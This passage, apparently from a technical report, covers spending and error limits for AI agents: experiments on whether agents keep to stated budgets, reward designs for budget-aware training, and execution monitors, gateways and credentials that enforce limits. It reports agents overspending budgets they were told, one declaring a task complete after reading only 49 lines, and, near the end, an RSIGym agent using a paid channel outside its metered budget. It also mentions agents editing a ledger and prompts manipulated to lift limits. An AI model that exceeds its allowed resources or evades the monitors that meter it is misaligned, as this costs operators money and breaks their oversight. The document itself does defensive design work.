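The experiment changed the prompts, the token cap and the iteration limit together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The token cap probably never stopped a run, because the longest run with a contract used at most about 30,000 tokens. This bound follows from the variance of 10.1 million, which implies a standard deviation of about 3,180 tokens, and from the sample size of 70, since no value in a sample that size can be more than 69/√70, or 8.25, standard deviations from the mean. The savings must have come from the other changes. Model calls fell by half and tokens per call fell by about 80%, which suggests that shorter histories or the prompts mattered as well as the number of calls.

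The research experiment gave 50 topics to a chain of three agents that shared 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report zero "conservation violations", which means that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the system halted it. A monitor that counts a call's tokens only after the call ends can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. The variance in output quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference came from one very poor run without a contract. With that run excluded, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

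In their third experiment, Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles in three modes. It solved 70% in an urgent mode with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, 76% with low reasoning effort and 60 seconds, and 86% with medium effort and 90 seconds. They present this as a trade-off between quality and resources. But 26% of the urgent runs timed out, compared with 10% of the 90-second runs. That 16-point gap equals the gap in success, so the longer time limit alone, without the extra reasoning, may explain the improvement.

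The fourth experiment covered 24 crisis-communication tasks. Agents with a quality threshold and an iteration limit used 23% fewer tokens than agents without them, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without them got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted an answer. The experiments give good evidence that contracts can make agents use fewer resources and behave more predictably, but little evidence about which limit to choose or how high to set it.

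### Error budgets for an agent's decisions

An error budget limits mistakes across many tasks, whereas a contract limits a single task. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply the usual error-budget formula to an agent's decisions, so a 99.5% target over 20,000 decisions permits 100 bad ones. Mistakes that count against the budget include invented actions, actions outside the agent's scope, policy breaches and cost overruns. Telukunta and colleagues would let an agent do more on its own while much of the budget remains, and require more human review as it runs low. They do not say how much autonomy an agent should have at each level of remaining budget, and their three studies of public incidents, products and deployments do not test the mechanism.

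The number of mistakes allowed depends on what counts as a decision. If the shop counts each ticket as one decision, it reaches 20,000 decisions in 20 days, and a 0.5% target permits 100 mistakes. If it counts six actions per ticket, the same tickets contain 120,000 decisions and the same target permits 600 mistakes. Somebody also has to find the mistakes. If 0.5% of decisions are bad, an employee who checks 200 at random should expect to find one mistake, which is too few to tell whether the agent is meeting its target.

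A plain count of errors gives a typo the same weight as a deleted database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead uses a language model to score the severity of each error from 0 to 10. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sets its budget in weighted failures, counting a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. It allows a customer-facing system 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests.

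For the shop, that allows ten typos a day, or one critical failure and four typos. A deleted database counts the same as six typos, so these weights are too close together for rare disasters. A larger weight for disasters would help, but the budget would still leave room for one deletion a day. An error budget is better suited to frequent, tolerable mistakes, with separate hard limits on actions that would be unacceptable even once.

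### Setting the shop's limits

To set its spending limits, the shop can start with a log of what ordinary tickets cost. The figures here are invented.

| Cost of ticket | Number of tickets | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.05 | 600 | $30.00 |
| $0.15 | 250 | $37.50 |
| $0.40 | 100 | $40.00 |
| $1.00 | 40 | $40.00 |
| $3.00 | 9 | $27.00 |
| $12.00 | 1 | $12.00 |
| All tickets | 1,000 | $186.50 |

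The average is about 19 cents, but a limit at the average would cut off 150 legitimate tickets. Bhati recommends tracking the 95th percentile divided by the median, which here is $0.40 / $0.05 = 8. The higher this ratio, the less useful the typical cost is for setting the limit.

The next table compares possible limits per ticket, assuming that a ticket that would exceed the limit uses its full allowance and then stops. The last column shows the cost if a fault makes all 1,000 tickets use their full allowance.

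| Limit per ticket | Legitimate tickets cut off | Cost of an ordinary day | Cost if every ticket reaches the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.40 | 50 | $127.50 | $400 |
| $1.00 | 10 | $157.50 | $1,000 |
| $3.00 | 1 | $177.50 | $3,000 |
| $12.00 | 0 | $186.50 | $12,000 |

Raising the limit from $1 to $3 adds $20 to spending on an ordinary day and lets nine more tickets finish, at about $2.20 each. That is probably cheaper than having employees finish them. The higher limit also triples the possible loss from a fault, but the shop can cap that loss with a daily limit.

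With the $3 limit, tickets cost 17.75 cents on average, so a busy day with 1,500 similar tickets costs about $266. A daily limit of $150 would cut off about 155 tickets on an ordinary day and 655 on the busy one. A $200 limit would cut off none on the ordinary day and about 373 on the busy one. A $300 limit would cut off none on either day.

The shop might therefore choose a daily limit of $300. But if a fault made every ticket cost $3, the first 100 would use up the budget and the agent would handle no more that day. The shop could add an hourly limit of $40, which leaves some margin if the busiest normal hour brings 150 tickets costing about $27. A fault that staff fix within the hour then costs at most $40 and leaves $260 for the rest of the day. The shop still needs the daily limit, since the hourly limit alone would allow $960 over 24 hours.

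One day's log is a poor guide to rare, expensive tickets. If three in every 1,000 tickets cost more than $12, a random log of 1,000 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. Once a limit is in force, the log no longer shows what the stopped tickets would have cost. The shop can find out by letting a small random sample of tickets run past the limit.

A generous limit can also hide that an agent is getting worse. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested a model after compressing it to save computing power. Failed tool calls rose from 1.45 to 3.64 per task, but because the test allowed ten errors, the score fell by only 1.3 points. With two errors allowed, the projected drop was 16.7 points. In the shop, the cost of the cheapest 600 tickets could double and add only $30 to the day's spending, well within the $300 limit. The shop should therefore track typical costs as well as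 how often tickets reach the limit.

Refunds need a separate calculation because a wrong refund costs far more than a few wasted tokens. Suppose legitimate refunds total $1,900 on the busiest day. The daily limit has to be at least that much to avoid blocking any of them, and no higher than the shop can afford to lose to a faulty agent. If the shop can afford to lose $2,500, it can set the limit anywhere from $1,900 to $2,500. If it can afford to lose only $1,000, no daily limit meets both conditions, and an employee will have to approve some of the refunds.

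## Whether an agent keeps to a budget it is told

The easiest way for the shop to apply its limits is to write them into the agent's instructions. This takes one sentence, such as "Spend no more than $3 on a ticket", while a hard limit needs software to enforce it. If agents reliably kept to their budgets, the shop wouldn't need that software.

### An experiment with a placebo

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the effects of telling an agent its budget and enforcing that budget. The agents repaired short faulty programs. On each turn, the agent submitted a complete program and learned only how many hidden tests it passed. The study included 5,835 runs, and its main experiment ran each of 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and it covered everything the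 model read and wrote. When the budget was enforced, software outside the agent blocked any call that might exceed it.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced? | Runs that solved the task | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| The budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
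| The budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The placebo was a sentence of similar length that told the agent its task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. It was included because adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves.

Stating the budget without enforcing it barely reduced the agent's use. On average, the agent used six times the stated budget, only 8% less than when it was given no budget. In 121 of the 544 runs, it continued until it reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

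Enforcing the cap without telling the agent about it lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved task by a factor of nearly 12. Much of the saving came from stopping runs that would have failed anyway. Without a cap or a budget sentence, 136 runs reached the safety ceiling, and these were nearly all of the failures. Each used at least about 23,000 tokens, so a quarter of the runs accounted for more than half of the tokens. But the cap also reduced the number of successful runs by 109. A looser cap would probably have preserved many of those successes, since on a second set of tasks the success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

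Announcing the cap did not raise success more than a placebo did. Success was 53.5% with no message, 57.9% with the announcement and 60.7% with the placebo. The difference between the announcement and the placebo was −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), which rules out the 10-point benefit that Nabi and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. With a cap of one attempt, the announcement did 4.2 points worse than the placebo. A countdown on every turn did no better than an irrelevant line on every turn (58.0% against 58.7%), and neither advice to plan nor a warning about the cutoff helped.

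It is unclear why an irrelevant sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues tried only one wording of this placebo in the main experiment, and its mention of evaluations may have contributed to the effect.

The experiment covers a narrow range of conditions. The main model was a compressed open model with 30 billion parameters, the tasks were single functions, and the caps allowed one to four attempts. An agent that can make only two attempts has little to plan, whether or not it knows its budget. A second, smaller model solved 11.1% of its runs without a cap and none with a cap, so its results are not evidence about the effect of disclosing the budget. Stronger models on longer tasks have more room to adapt to a budget they are told.

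### Stronger models on longer tasks

*Agent in a Bottle* tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to label millions of product listings, search results or documents within its limits on time and weighted tokens. The agents were told in their instructions that the run would end when either budget ran out, and they could check what remained at any time.

Even so, 21 of the 60 runs ended at the token cap, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, its reasoning included a plan to monitor the budget, but it then launched a script that labelled thousands of items through separate model calls, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking the balance between steps does little to prevent this when a single step can use up the remaining budget.

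Some agents instead stopped too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of a file, concluded that there were only 49 items, and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

The experimenters repeated the 21 runs with the cutoff switched off to measure how much the cap had hurt performance. Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Several other results hardly changed. Every agent was told about the budget, so these runs can't show whether disclosure helped. They do show that strong models can be told their budget, have the means to track it, and still run out with nothing to deliver.

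### Forecasting the rest of a task

To keep to a budget, an agent has to know roughly how much of it the rest of the task will use. Bai and colleagues found that models forecast this badly before starting, but their forecasts might improve as they work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by having five models do box-pushing puzzles, search for information, work on software problems and manage a simulated warehouse.

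The experimenters first let the agent complete a task with no budget constraint, recording every step and the resources it uses. They then replay the recording to the same model, stopping after each step to tell it what it has used so far and ask how much more it will need. The model must give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it cannot finish. Forecasts also use tokens, and replaying keeps these separate from the tokens used on the task.

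For a run that eventually succeeds, a forecast scores zero if the true remaining cost R falls outside the range, or if the model declares the task impossible. Otherwise:

score = max(0, 1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R)

If the task needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. A forecast of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it leaves out 1,000. A forecast of 0 to 2,000 also scores 0 because it is correct but too wide to be useful.

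Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on the warehouse task, where its forecast range contained the true cost 50.2% of the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting, and later forecasts were not reliably better than earlier ones. As the run went on, Gemini became better at judging whether it could solve a puzzle, while Qwen3-235B became worse at judging whether it could solve a software problem.

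The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These forecasts could still be used to stop failing runs early. Lin and colleagues calculated that if a program had ended each run as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest saving but also the most false alarms, predicting that the task was impossible in 6.6% of its forecasts on runs that went on to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest saving and a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

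One likely reason the savings are so large, even though the models recognise failure late, is that a single alarm ends the run. If a model calls a task that will fail feasible 80% of the time, and its answers are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in five steps is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The savings were near zero on the search tasks, which usually ended before an alarm could help. The figures leave out the resources used to ask for a forecast at every step, so the net saving would be smaller.

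An operator could use such a rule to stop hopeless tickets early. The operator would still need a hard limit, because many failed runs never raised an alarm. Opus 4.7 raised one in only 62 of its 169 failures.

### Staying under budget and spending well

An agent can stay within its budget by giving up, so *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 304 tasks designed to separate thrift from good judgement. Each task gives the agent a budget in abstract units and lists how many units each action uses. A local search uses 18, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a deep research tool 260. In some tasks a search that uses few units finds the answer, while others require deep research. An agent succeeds if it consults the evidence, answers correctly and stays within the budget.

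When calling the priced tools directly, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 3.9% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4% and Claude Sonnet on 24.0%. On tasks where cheap evidence was enough, Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. GPT-5.4 spent the least on average, largely because it stopped early or answered from memory.

The experimenters then varied the budget to see whether the agents would adapt. On 115 tasks that required deep research, the necessary steps cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the research tool with a budget of 202, which was too small to pay for it, but it also used the tool only once with 370 and only three times with 644. On 72 tasks that needed only cheap evidence, Gemini spent larger budgets on deep research it did not need, using it on 1.4% of tasks with a budget of 90 and 19.4% with a budget of 480.

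The success rates partly reflect the tool-calling loop's limit of ten turns. Coding agents that received the tasks as files succeeded on 54% to 65% of them, but Wu and colleagues did not measure those agents' spending by the same price list. The budget tests ran each task once at each budget. They are better evidence that the tested models ignored or misused their budgets than that all models do.

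The shop therefore can't conclude from a low bill that its agent is spending well. An agent that closes difficult tickets after one cheap search would stay well under $3 but leave customers' problems unsolved.

### Training an agent to keep to its budget

Much of this behaviour may come from training that rewards an agent for finishing its task regardless of the resources it used. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) changed the reward and trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, mainly on errands in simulated apps. The budgets limited steps, app calls or tokens, and the agents saw their total and remaining budget at every turn.

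Before this training, the models often overspent despite the running balance. With 36 steps, the larger model solved 37% of its tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. With token budgets, the larger model kept to the limit in fewer than half of its runs.

The study includes ten budget-based rewards, two of which are "Gate" and "Gate-Neg". The simplest rewards differ only in how they treat a run that exceeds its budget.

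| Result of the run | Task reward only | Gate | Gate-Neg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failed within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Failed over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Gate-Neg ranks failing within the budget above solving the task over budget. Its agents generally kept to their budgets most often, but they gave up some successes to do so. Across all settings, their success rate within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate.

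A method called Dual came closest to the best, at 2.9 points. It subtracts two penalties from the task reward when a run overspends. One grows with the size of the overspend, and the other is a price that rises during training while more than 5% of runs at that budget overspend:

reward = task result − ½ × min(overspend / budget, 1) − price

With a penalty of 0.3, a run that solves its task 40% over budget earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The penalty cannot exceed 0.5, so solving a task over budget never earns less than failing within it. Training therefore cannot guarantee the 5% target, since an agent may still do better by going over budget on a hard task.

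Agents trained with the better rewards learned to adjust how they worked to their budget. The larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step when it had ten steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32. A model trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget. The improvement carried over to budgets the agents had not seen in training and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

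Stopping training runs at the budget worked less well than letting them continue and giving no reward to those that overspent, with average gaps of 7.6 and 3.3 points. A model whose runs always stop at the limit never learns from what happens beyond it. An operator can therefore have good reason to let an agent overspend in simulation but still enforce the limit in deployment.

Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, and repeated runs of one method differed by around ten points at some budgets, so the ranking of the leading methods is uncertain. The gain over untrained models is much better supported. Each agent managed only one kind of resource. No method kept every run within budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget in deployment still requires a cutoff.

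### What disclosure is good for

A stated budget can still help an agent plan. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude a running countdown, so that it can do the most important work first and report its progress before the budget runs out. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, describes the same feature as advisory, not a hard cap. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a separate Anthropic control that lets a developer set a maximum cost for an agent's session and pauses the session when spending reaches it.

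The shop could use both kinds of limit by telling the agent that it has $2.50 for a ticket and enforcing $3. The agent could then use the last 50 cents to finish an email or leave notes for an employee. Nabi and colleagues tried something similar, stating a budget 512 tokens below the real cap, and success was no higher than with the placebo. But their experiment gave no credit for a half-repaired program, whereas a half-finished ticket with clear notes saves an employee time. Their result therefore does not show whether a countdown helps an agent leave unfinished work in a usable state.

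A stated budget gives no guarantee because it doesn't limit how far a run can exceed it. Suppose the agent keeps to $3 on 99% of the shop's 1,000 daily tickets. The other ten cost more, and nothing in the agent's instructions determines how much more. Better training can make such runs rarer, but the shop's largest possible loss stays the same until something outside the agent can block its next call.

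Training on token budgets does not address a customer's incentive to persuade the agent that a refund limit doesn't apply. Mandiant's test showed that a false story can work. An agent that handles each ticket in a separate conversation also cannot keep to a daily total unless it has access to the cost of the other tickets.

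## Placing the limit where the agent cannot avoid it

Software that can block an agent's next call is an execution monitor, a program that watches another program's steps and stops it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system kernels work this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the current run up to the present step.

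Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid a definite bad event, such as "Send no messages after reading a file." The rule "Serve every customer who pays" is not a safety property, because a seller who has kept a customer waiting may still serve them later, so the seller has not definitely broken the rule at any point.

### Why a monitor can enforce a spending limit

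Suppose an agent's actions carry charges c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, none of them negative. A budget of B requires that, after every action n:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

This rule meets the three requirements in Schneider's analysis:

- One run is enough to judge it. The monitor adds up the charges in that run, and other runs make no difference.
- A violation is permanent. No later action can bring the total back down, because no charge is negative.
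- A violation happens at a definite step. Even in a run that never ends, the total can exceed B only if some particular action takes it past B.

The second point fails if the rule covers only the final bill and suppliers can issue credits. A run that is $10 over budget might receive a $20 credit and finish under budget. Limiting total charges, without subtracting credits, is therefore simpler.

To enforce the limit B, the monitor keeps a running total S of charges, starting at zero. Before each action, it needs an upper bound u on the action's charge, and it allows the action only if S + u ≤ B. The true charge c is at most u, so the new total S + c is also at most B. A refused action adds nothing. The total therefore stays within B no matter how many actions the agent attempts or why.

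Suppose 30 cents remain of the shop's $3 limit for a ticket. The monitor allows a model call that can cost at most 25 cents and refuses one that can cost up to 40 cents. Schneider's monitor ends the whole run when the agent attempts the second call, but the limit also holds if the monitor refuses only that call and lets the agent do something cheaper.

The proof requires that the monitor observe every action that carries a charge, have an upper bound on the charge before the action starts, and be able to refuse the action. If some actions bypass the monitor, B limits only the charges from the rest. If each charge is known only after the action, as in Ye and Tan's monitor, the total can exceed B by the charge for one action, or for several if they run at the same time.

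*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents that use tools. Ray wants a monitor to be sound, meaning it never lets a run break the rule, and transparent, meaning it never interferes with a run that obeys the rule. In one of Ray's examples, a monitor caps how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. It can enforce this cap exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, because every transfer request includes the amount. With a model call, the final cost isn't known at the time of the request. A monitor that relies on an upper bound is still sound, but it refuses some calls that would have fit within the budget, so a closer estimate of each call's cost leaves less of the budget unused.

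Ray also proves that no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The monitor can't take back a payment, and blocking one would interfere with runs that were going to confirm it. The shop has the same problem with refunds and the emails that explain them. It could give the agent a single tool that issues the refund and sends the email. The guarantee would then depend on the tool's code, which the shop can test.

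### Events that a monitor can only observe

Some safety properties are still impossible to enforce. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program cannot prevent a violation of this rule, because time keeps passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can observe time passing but cannot stop it. Similarly, a monitor can stop the shop's agent from acting on a ticket after ten minutes, but it can't ensure that the agent resolves every ticket within ten minutes.

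Some charges also build up over time. If an agent rents a machine for $2 an hour, the rent continues even after the monitor stops the agent. If $10 is left in the budget, the monitor could allow only rentals that end automatically within five hours, and deduct the full cost from the budget at the start. The whole cost is then counted when the agent requests the rental, and the monitor can refuse that request.

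An error budget has this problem too, since a monitor can refuse new software releases but not the failures themselves.

A limit on *wrong* refunds fails for a different reason. The monitor can refuse any refund, so the shop can guarantee a limit on the total, but the monitor cannot reliably identify wrong ones. Ray makes this distinction between a transfer cap, which needs only arithmetic, and a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which needs a judgement about the text. If a fallible model makes that judgement, the operator has to trade off missed violations against wrongly blocked emails.

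### Averages over many runs

Performance targets often concern averages across runs, which a monitor cannot enforce by watching one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why by distinguishing rules about individual runs from hyperproperties, which are rules about the whole set of runs a system can produce. A limit on the mean response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how slow the others are. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists information flow and robustness as other requirements that cannot be judged one run at a time.

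Watching more runs does not solve the problem. Clarkson and Schneider point out that enough quick responses later could always bring the mean response time below the limit. No finite record can therefore prove a violation, so the monitor never reaches a point where it has to step in.

The same applies to expected harm. Suppose the shop wants its agent's mistakes to cost at most $5 per ticket on average. If a mistake on one of the first ten tickets costs $200, the average is $20, but it falls to $5 after 30 more tickets without a loss. A record without losses is also weak evidence that the agent meets the limit. If one ticket in 10,000 causes a $100,000 loss, that risk alone adds $10 to the expected cost of each ticket, yet there is a 90% chance that 1,000 tickets will pass without such a loss.

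A limit on each run can also guarantee a limit on the average, but it often has to be too strict. Clarkson and Schneider note that a cap on the maximum response time in every run is a safety property. The shop could likewise cap refunds at $5 per ticket, which would keep the average refund below $5 but block most legitimate refunds. Its existing $200 rule guarantees only that the average is no more than $200.

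A better option is to treat the whole day as one run with one ledger. A $2,500 limit on the day's refunds is then a safety property. It keeps the average refund to $2.50 or less on a day with 1,000 tickets, and allows an average of $25 on a day with 100. The shop can enforce the total, but the average is still a target that someone has to check afterwards.

### Where the monitor can sit

An enforcement point is a component that an action must pass through and that can block it. An agent's actions pass through several, and each provides different information.

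| Enforcement point | What it can observe | How fast it can act | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls on the operator's account and their token counts | Before a call, if it keeps a live count; hours later, if it uses billing data | Refunds, emails, and models from other providers |
| Gateway, which relays requests to models or tools | The requests sent through it and their contents | Before each request | Traffic that takes another route |
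| Agent framework, the software that runs the agent's loop | Each step, and the run it belongs to | Before each step | Calls made by programs that the agent writes and runs |
| Operating system | Files, processes and network connections | Before a local change takes effect | What a remote service does with a request |
| Tool credentials | Requests that use a particular credential | Before the tool acts | Actions that use another credential |
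| Payment network | The amount, payee and time of each payment | When it authorises the payment | Harm that involves no payment, and some later adjustments |

The provider's limit is a useful backstop for the gateway's. If someone steals the shop's model key and uses it elsewhere, the calls never reach the shop's gateway, but the provider can still count them.

### Refusing a request or reacting to the bill

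Products that offer a "budget" can differ by hours in how quickly they act. Microsoft describes both fast and slow controls for Foundry, its service for building and running agents on the Azure cloud. A gateway can limit a project's tokens per minute and its total tokens over a period from an hour to a year. It rejects requests over the rate limit with error code 429 and requests over the quota with 403. Azure's financial budgets work from billing data, so they can send alerts or start an automated response only after the agent has spent the money.

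The gateway limits are not exact either. Each gateway keeps its own count, so a quota of one million tokens at each of three gateways could let through three million. Simultaneous requests can also temporarily exceed a limit, according to the documentation for Microsoft's *llm token limit policy*. The gateway receives a call's final token count only when the response returns. If 20 calls of 10,000 tokens each start while 5,000 tokens remain, the total could end up 195,000 over the quota. Microsoft describes such overshoots as small, but their size depends on the number and size of simultaneous calls.

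A token quota also leaves the bill uncertain because tokens differ in price. Microsoft is developing dollar budgets that act closer to the agent.

Snowflake, which runs a cloud data platform, offers a budget that acts only at intervals. Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* explains that an administrator attaches a tag to an agent, sets a monthly limit in credits, and writes a procedure that revokes access when spending reaches the limit. Snowflake compares spending with the limit periodically, and may take up to eight hours to act after the agent exceeds it. A faster setting reduces this to two hours. In the meantime:

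overshoot ≤ highest spending rate × delay

At $178 an hour, the research agents that kept asking each other for clarification could have overshot a limit by $1,424 during an eight-hour delay, or $356 during a two-hour delay. Either delay could be too long to stop the accounting agent, which did its damage in less than an hour.

A slow check can still give a firm limit if something else restricts the rate of spending. If a gateway refuses any request that would take spending above $40 in any 60 minutes, an eight-hour delay in the check allows at most $320 of overspending. The operator can set the monthly limit $320 lower to allow for this.

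Snowflake's budget also misses some of an agent's use. If a request starts in Snowflake CoWork, a separate product, and then calls the agent, Snowflake charges the use to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent's tag does not include it. Revoking access may also fail to stop a user who can reach the agent through a second role.

### Following one run through many calls

A gateway usually counts requests by the key the caller presents. An agent's run may use several keys, programs and providers, so no single count shows what the run has cost. TokenOps, an open-source system from Microsoft, instead gives each run an identifier and wraps the functions the agent uses to call models and tools. Before each call, the wrapper checks what the run has spent and can allow the call, shorten it, send it to a cheaper model or refuse it.

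A serious bug in an early version let two agents spend $4 from a shared budget of $2. One agent searched for information and the other summarised its findings. Each agent's program kept its own total in memory and started from zero, so each could spend the full $2. Microsoft fixed this by moving the total into one ledger that both agents use.

In its strict setting, TokenOps reads the shared ledger before every call, which takes time. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the shared total just after the call. This is faster but can miss recent spending by another agent, so an operator who needs a hard limit should use the strict setting.

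Microsoft compared TokenOps with no controls, using 27 scored trials of two agent systems. The average cost of a run fell by 79%, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The test was small, and finishing within the cap does not mean the agent got the right answer. The comparison also combines cheaper models, shorter prompts and hard stops, so it doesn't show how much each saved.

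A wrapper in the agent framework counts only calls that go through it. If the agent can write and run a program, that program may contact a service directly. *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends placing cost controls outside the agent's loop. It suggests applying rules at the AgentCore Gateway, through which agents reach their tools, so that a manipulated prompt cannot change the limit. AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because each call can incur both the tool's fee and the cost of the tokens the model uses to read the result.

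### Checking changes before they take effect

The operating system can observe what a program does even if the agent wrote it a moment earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable layer on top of the real files. The monitor records the command's requests to the kernel, holds outgoing network traffic, and infers which files the command read, copied or tried to send. If the policy allows all of these actions, the monitor makes the changes real and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

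In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because it has tracked the confidential data into the report. Deciding exactly whether information has leaked would require comparing the run with other possible runs, so Tether enforces a stricter rule that it can check on one run. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if no data passed between them.

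This caution led Tether to block 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs in tests on two coding benchmarks. In the same tests, it stopped every attack whose actions it could trace. That result excludes attacks that worked through databases or background services, which Tether can block entirely but cannot follow in detail, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data.

Sistla and colleagues' design would suit a limit on deleted files, although they did not test budgets. The monitor could count exactly how many files were deleted in the disposable layer before any deletion became permanent. It could not do this for a remote customer database, because those deletions happen outside the agent's machine. Commands to delete one record and to delete all of them both leave the machine as data sent over a connection.

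### Credentials and payments

A limit on remote effects has to be enforced closer to the service that carries them out. The shop can put its refund limit in a small program that holds the credential for the payment service. The agent can ask this program for a refund, but has no credential to issue one itself. The program adds up the day's refunds and refuses any request that would take the total over the limit.

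Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes this arrangement for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The programs behind the agent's tools hold the credentials and never return them to the agent. A gateway checks the details of each request as well as the tool's name, because the same tool can be used for routine or harmful actions. For instance, changing the number of running copies of an application is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the application down. Kubernetes itself enforces a second rule against this, even if the agent gets past the gateway with a stolen credential. Podala Narasimha does not measure how well the design resists attacks, and notes that the design cannot detect unwise actions that its rules permit.

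For purchases, the limit can sit in the payment system. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes a service that pays when a website charges an agent for access. When the site answers a request with the code 402 (payment required), the service pays from a digital wallet and sends the site proof, without interrupting the agent's work. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, each payment takes place within a session that has a time limit and can have a budget. AWS denies further payments once the session expires or reaches its budget, so if the operator sets no budget, only the time limit applies.

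Some sellers charge by use and cannot name a price beforehand. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that the service now lets an agent agree to a maximum instead of a fixed price, which gives a monitor the upper bound it needs. If $1 remains in the session, the monitor can safely allow a purchase with a maximum of 80 cents without knowing the final price.

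A session covers a single interaction with an agent. If the shop opened one $3 session for each of its 1,000 daily tickets, the agent could spend $3,000 on purchases without exceeding any session's budget, so the shop would also need a daily total. AWS offers a toolkit that lets a coding agent open sessions. An agent that could both open sessions and spend from them could open a new one whenever the old budget ran out, so the operator has to keep the two permissions separate.

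### Complete mediation

In computer security, complete mediation is the requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor. Schneider pairs it with isolation, which means that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor's records or rules. Without isolation, an agent could get around its budget by editing the ledger of what it has used.

Complete mediation is hard because there may be many ways to do the same thing. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has identified every way the program can send one. For agents, Podala Narasimha would block all network connections by default and then open a few. In one sample configuration, the agent can reach only the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network addresses, and it has to make any change to the cluster through the gateway.

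That configuration controls changes better than it controls spending. Its design makes the gateway optional for model calls, so the agent has a direct connection to the model provider. A token budget at the gateway would miss any call made over that connection. An operator who wants to enforce the budget has to block that connection as well.

Mediation can be incomplete even with one central ledger. In *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out AI research with paid services, and every service checks the agent's remaining budget with a shared authorisation program before it acts. When the budget runs out, the system also stops training runs that are already in progress. One agent nevertheless used a paid channel outside the metered budget. A ledger does not record spending that bypasses it, so an operator also has to test for unmetered channels.

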